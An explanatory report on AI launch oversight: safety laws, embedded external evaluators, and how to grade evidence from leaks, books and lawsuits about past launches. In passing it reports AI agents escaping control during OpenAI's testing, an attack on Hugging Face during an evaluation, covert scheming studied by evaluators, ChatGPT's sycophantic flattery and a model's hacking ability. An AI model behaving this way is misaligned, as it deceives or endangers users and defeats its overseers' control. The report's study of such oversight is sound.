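In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show that they comply, lists harmful manipulation among these risks. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or recall a model, but it does not approve launches in advance.

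Most of the launches described here took place before any of these duties applied. The table gives an assessment of what would have happened if the duties had been in force.

| Law | Cases it would probably have reached | Cases it would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability (the law was in force); GPT-4o's late system card, if the model was large enough | Bing Chat, Bard, the April 2025 update, Meta's companions, Grok's images |
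| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | GPT-4o's compressed tests, if auditors checked them against OpenAI's framework | Faults in manner that no framework covered |
| EU AI Act | GPT-4o's disputed persuasion score; GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Bing's insults; the April 2025 flattery is arguable |

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after the model's May 2024 launch, which would have been too late under SB 53 if the law had applied. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and OpenAI has not disclosed how many it used for GPT-4o. Publishing the card on time would not have given the safety team longer to test the model, though it might have made the company more reluctant to rely on preliminary results.

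For the other cases, general law has mattered more. New Mexico obtained limits on Meta's companions through its consumer protection and public nuisance case. California sued OpenAI on similar grounds on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

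OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing over ChatGPT's treatment of its users, and their claims included that it encouraged paranoia.

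No court has ruled on California's claims. California is seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also cites more than 80 occasions when OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint would pay only $200,000, so the court orders could matter far more than the money. The attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only at launch would not have prevented it.

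### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies and four others signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to use "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

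The companies and evaluators soon disagreed over publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information.

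Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

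OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it offered them materials such as source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, and linked the work to the White House accord. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models might covertly work against OpenAI's intentions. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

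This access is substantial, but much less than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk properly to staff. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

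Apollo has access only to the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because a finding is unfavourable.

Under these limits, an evaluator in April 2025 could not have read the Slack channel where the team that found the ChatGPT update too flattering had reportedly discussed sycophancy. If a tester had mentioned the problem in conversation, Apollo's terms would have let it publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. thezvi explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

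Thezvi welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

Transluce may come closest to examining a launch decision. Its first project, lasting six weeks, covers the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training. The two organisations plan a second study of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which OpenAI would show Transluce how test results inform its model release decisions.

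## How far to trust leaks, books, lawsuits and whistleblowers

Until evaluators such as Transluce can study launch decisions from inside a company, outsiders must rely on postmortems, leaks, books and lawsuits. The people behind these sources choose what to include and usually have something to gain. The penalty for a false account ranges from prosecution for perjury to nothing.

### What companies publish and what staff leak

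A company's postmortem is most believable where it embarrasses the company, as OpenAI's postmortem on its April 2025 update did. But the company has a reputation to repair and chooses what to leave out. Readers can check a postmortem against system cards, release dates and what employees say later.

A spokesperson's quick reply to a reporter deserves less trust, because the spokesperson may not have had time to find out what happened. A company's silence can also mislead. Semafor criticised Microsoft in 2023 for not revealing at first that it had tested its chatbot in India, or what users there had told it.

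A leaked document shows what someone wrote before the outcome of the launch was known. The Google employees who called Bard dangerous in an internal discussion could not have been exaggerating to fit a later scandal. But the leaker decides which pages a reporter sees, and may have left out a sensible reply to the complaint. Leakers may want to warn the public, stop a product or settle a score, and readers seldom learn which. Reporters can ask the company whether the document is genuine. Meta confirmed that the passage on romantic talk with children existed when it called the passage an error.

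### Insiders and books

Unnamed insiders can describe meetings that left no documents. The three people who told The Washington Post about GPT-4o's rushed tests asked for anonymity "for fear of retaliation", according to *OpenAI Promised to Make its AI Safe* (2024). That is a good reason, but readers can't tell how close each source was to the events. The reporter normally knows who the sources are and can ask for messages or a calendar entry to support their accounts.

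Companies also speak through anonymous representatives, and one from OpenAI defended GPT-4o's testing. According to Sun Journal, he said the preparedness team had the full support of top executives, but The Decoder quotes him conceding that the approach was "just not the best way to do it". He also agreed with the critics that the final tests took one week. Because his interest was the opposite of theirs, his agreement is better evidence than a fourth critic's account would have been.

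People who give their names are easier to check, because readers can find out what job they held and the company can respond. They may gain an audience by speaking, but often lose colleagues and money. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he "didn't want to end up working on the Titanic of AI", The Decoder reports. His remark explains why he resigned but doesn't identify a fault in any product. A whistleblower's account of a launch is much stronger evidence if they saw the decision being made than if they heard about it from a colleague.

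A book author has more time than a daily reporter to find people and compare their memories. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman is the main source for the dispute over three enhancements to GPT-4. But books are also written to sell, and a smooth story can hide that a whole scene rests on one person's memory. Directors who lost their seats when Altman returned had strong reason to want their version in print. Many readers know the book only from summaries of an excerpt, which tend to drop its qualifications. Endnotes help, as does later testimony from people the author didn't interview.

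### Complaints, documents and testimony

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is a set of allegations. The plaintiff's lawyers write it to win, and US law generally protects them from libel claims over its contents. The Raine family, for example, still has to prove its claim that Altman bypassed safety protocols for GPT-4o. A judge's refusal to dismiss a complaint isn't evidence for the allegations, because at that stage the judge normally assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law offers a remedy.

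Discovery produces better evidence, because each side must hand over documents it would rather keep private. The internal messages about Meta's AI companions became public through a court filing. The side that files such documents chooses the extracts, but its opponent has the originals. Meta accused New Mexico of cherry-picking, and filing the missing messages would be the most convincing way to support that accusation.

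A document from the time can be very strong evidence for a narrow claim. During Altman's brief removal in 2023, he texted Mira Murati asking whether things were moving "directionally good or bad". She answered, "Sam this is very bad," according to Fortune (2026). The exchange shows what she told him that day, but not whether the directors were right to fire him.

A deposition is testimony that a witness gives to lawyers under oath, usually before the trial. Futurism's *Under Oath* describes a video of Murati's. A witness who knowingly lies can be punished for perjury, so the oath discourages invention, but it doesn't guard against bad memory. It also helps most with what the witness saw or heard herself. Murati could swear to what Altman told her about GPT-4 Turbo and to what Jason Kwon told her. If she had only heard about those conversations from a colleague, her oath would have established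 little more than that the colleague had described them to her.

Lawyers choose the questions a witness answers, and some put the whole story into the question so that the witness only has to agree. A transcript lets readers see which words came from the witness. It also gives the other side a record to compare with documents and earlier statements.

Lawyers' own statements in court are argument. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports that, at the close of Musk's case against OpenAI, the company's lawyer told jurors that "every other important witness in the case corroborates" Altman. The jurors had already heard Murati contradict Altman about the legal department. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told them that the defendants could not win if the jury did not believe Altman. The defendants won, but the jury did not have to decide whether it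 believed Altman.

### How Musk v. Altman ended

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he had missed a three-year limit on his claims that OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed both claims and a related one against Microsoft.

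The first question on the verdict form was whether Musk had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that if jurors answered yes, they were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had done what he alleged. The jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for that finding, but the court did not rule on the merits.

Even a ruling on the merits might have left the disputes over the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) unresolved. Musk's claims were about money and OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and his lawyers used the testimony about safety reviews mainly to attack Altman's honesty. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Nears an Ego-Driven End* (2026) observed that the trial had depended more on credibility than on documents. A jury can believe a witness on some subjects and not others, and this jury did not have to explain its view of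 any witness.

Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (The Decoder, 2026). Normally he would have to wait, because some of his other claims are still before the trial court. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the dismissed claims, which would let him appeal at once. As of 10 August, the judge had not granted that request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq.

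The rest of the case concerns competition between AI companies and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. On 1 July the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, for the antitrust claims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex (2026). A settlement could end the whole dispute without a court deciding which witnesses told the truth.

### Musk's interest as a competitor

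Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. He asked for damages of $134 billion or $150 billion, depending on the report, and for Altman's removal from OpenAI's board. The money would have gone to charity, but a weaker OpenAI would have helped Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Altman accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI for that reason.

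OpenAI also argued that Musk had been content with a for-profit company when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk has a second lawsuit against OpenAI, in Texas, over its partnership with Apple. TheWrap's *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* reports that his companies settled with Apple but kept their claims against OpenAI.

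Musk's interests are a good reason to be suspicious of his description of OpenAI's safety record and of what his lawyers chose to read aloud, but not to dismiss Murati or Toner, who did not bring the lawsuit. Former OpenAI people have their own, differing interests. Murati runs a competing company, and Toner had to justify a decision that cost her a seat on the board. A message written in 2023 means the same thing regardless of whose lawyer found it, but readers still need to know what the lawyer left out.

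### Did Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without approval?

In a June 2024 New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without first getting the DSB's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4. Kokotajlo's claim was therefore secondhand, and even his colleagues seem to have been unsure which model it was.

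Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed the claim, saying the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In that case, the DSB would presumably have had nothing to review. But Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Microsoft later confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. This confirmation is strong evidence that the tests used GPT-4, because Microsoft had previously denied it.

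Madhyamam is a second-hand source for this reversal, however, and quotes no statement from Microsoft. It dates the confirmation to after the 7 April New Yorker investigation it was summarising. That timing is doubtful because Microsoft may have corrected itself much earlier, after the Times printed Shaw's denial, and a summary could easily confuse the two articles.

The reported reversal also covers only Microsoft's use of GPT-4, not whether the DSB had approved it. The evidence that it had no approval comes from Kokotajlo, Hagey's book, the New Yorker investigation and Rosie Campbell's testimony. Tasha McCauley's testimony gives some support, though her answer, as published, was about what Altman disclosed.

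These five accounts are probably not independent. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker, somebody told McCauley about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey's book contains a similar account. Both versions very likely originated with McCauley or somebody else who was at the meeting. Kokotajlo and Campbell both worked at OpenAI and could have heard about the test from the same colleagues.

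The number of original sources matters a great deal. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each account is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true. Five independent accounts would raise the odds to 32 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. If all five repeat one person, the odds would be only 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The real figure is probably between the two.

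Documents could be more independent sources than any of these people. The New Yorker drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal papers, including memos by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. But Amodei left OpenAI before 2022, so nothing he wrote there can be evidence about the test, and Madhyamam does not link Sutskever's memos to it.

The accounts also differ on what OpenAI knew. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test, yet Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, but then Altman may not have known enough to tell the directors. Kokotajlo said the DSB learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

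Kokotajlo's published account does not date those reports. If they came from India in 2022, complaints like Deepa Gupta's had reached people who could understand them before the February 2023 preview, and Microsoft would have a much weaker excuse for the Bing launch. But he may have meant the newspaper stories of February 2023, which appeared after the preview opened.

Microsoft very probably tested GPT-4 in India, and probably before the DSB had reviewed it. The undated mention of a GPT-4 review by Microsoft is consistent with either version. A dated copy of the review file would settle whether the test had approval. An investigator would also need Altman's messages from the weeks before the board meeting to establish what he knew.

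### Who merged India with GPT-4 Turbo?

The India test and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo happened about a year apart, though some press accounts make them look like a single event. Only the GPT-4 Turbo argument involved Altman's claim about legal clearance.

TechCrunch describes the test in India as one of the "red flags" that led the directors to fire Altman in 2023. Its next sentence says "that incident" came after Murati and Sutskever had complained about his management. "That incident" presumably means the firing, but a hurried reader could think it means the test, and so date the test to autumn 2023, when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo. Windows Central follows its description of the India test with a denial by OpenAI's lead counsel. In Hagey's account, the lawyer denied having cleared GPT-4 Turbo, a separate matter from the India test.

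In the deposition extracts that Heath published, McCauley answered a separate question about each event and mentioned screenshots only in connection with the legal department. The confusion therefore seems to come from reporters, or from readers of condensed reports, rather than from McCauley. She could have been less clear in parts of the deposition that Heath did not quote.

Mistakenly combining the events makes it appear that Altman lied about legal clearance so that Microsoft could test GPT-4 on the public. No witness made an accusation that strong, and Murati's testimony does not support it because her evidence concerns a later model.

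### What keeps witnesses quiet

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the terms in May 2024 after they became public. Until then, former employees' silence was poor evidence that they had no criticisms. The terms also affected who spoke to reporters, because those with more equity had more reason to stay silent or ask for anonymity.

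In June 2024 a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of "a culture of recklessness and secrecy", in the words of a Times article quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. That month's "Right to Warn" open letter asked AI companies not to use agreements to suppress concerns about risk or retaliate against people who raised them. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about involved no illegal conduct.

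California's SB 53 now fills part of that gap. It protects employees whose job is to address serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to colleagues who can act on it. But a tester who thought a chatbot was too flattering could rarely show a danger as large as the law requires. Staff at X who warned that sexual images might be illegal would have a better claim under ordinary whistleblower law. Neither protection gives employees a general right to share company files with a newspaper, so regulators may learn of warnings that the public never sees.

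Lawsuits can reveal some of what former employees have kept quiet, because a court can order them to testify whatever their exit agreements contain. But a court can do this only after somebody sues.

### Grading the main claims

The table below grades the evidence for each claim, not how serious the claim would be if true. Evidence is strong if it is an admission that hurts the company, a document from the time, or first-hand testimony that other evidence supports. It is fair if it consists of several accounts that may share an origin, or an account that the person accused has answered without denying the main fact. It is weak if it comes from second-hand or unnamed sources with little other support. A claim is unproven if it remains an allegation or a guess about what somebody knew.

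| Episode | Claim | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | A user reported a hostile Bing chatbot to Microsoft in November 2022 | Forum thread with a reply from Microsoft | Strong |
| Bing Chat | The people who approved the launch knew of that complaint | None; an executive said his team had missed some cases | Unproven |
| India test | Microsoft used GPT-4 | Sworn testimony; Microsoft's reported reversal | Fair; strong if the reversal is confirmed |
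| India test | The DSB had not approved it | Testimony, a book and press accounts, perhaps with a common origin | Fair |
| GPT-4 enhancements | Altman told directors that the DSB had approved all three | Hagey's book; McCauley's agreement with a lawyer's question | Fair |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman told Murati that lawyers had exempted the model | Murati's first-hand testimony; McCauley's recollection of screenshots | Strong |
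| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman knew this was false | Kwon's different account, relayed by Murati | Unproven |
| Bard | Gennai removed a recommendation against release | Two unnamed people; Gennai's explanation of why it did not belong | Fair |
| Bard | She played down the risks | Unnamed people; Gennai says she added risks | Weak |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | The final tests for catastrophic risks took about a week | Unnamed critics and an unnamed company representative agree | Strong |
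| GPT-4o, May 2024 | The rushed launch caused Adam Raine's death | The family's complaint, which OpenAI disputes | Unproven |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI put user ratings ahead of testers' doubts | OpenAI's postmortem | Strong |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Return visits decided the choice of model | Current and former employees; no record of the decision | Weak |
| Meta's companions | Safety staff objected in writing in early 2024 | Internal messages in a court filing | Strong |
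| Meta's companions | Zuckerberg personally rejected parental controls | One employee's report of what managers said | Weak |
| Grok's image tools | Staff warned management before the December 2025 release | Two unnamed people; the dates are unclear | Weak |
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo advised against deploying an early version | Anthropic's system card | Strong |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release after poor behaviour in tests | Statement by OpenAI's head of safety systems | Strong |
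| GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety was the only reason | OpenAI's account; the company was also under political pressure | Unproven |
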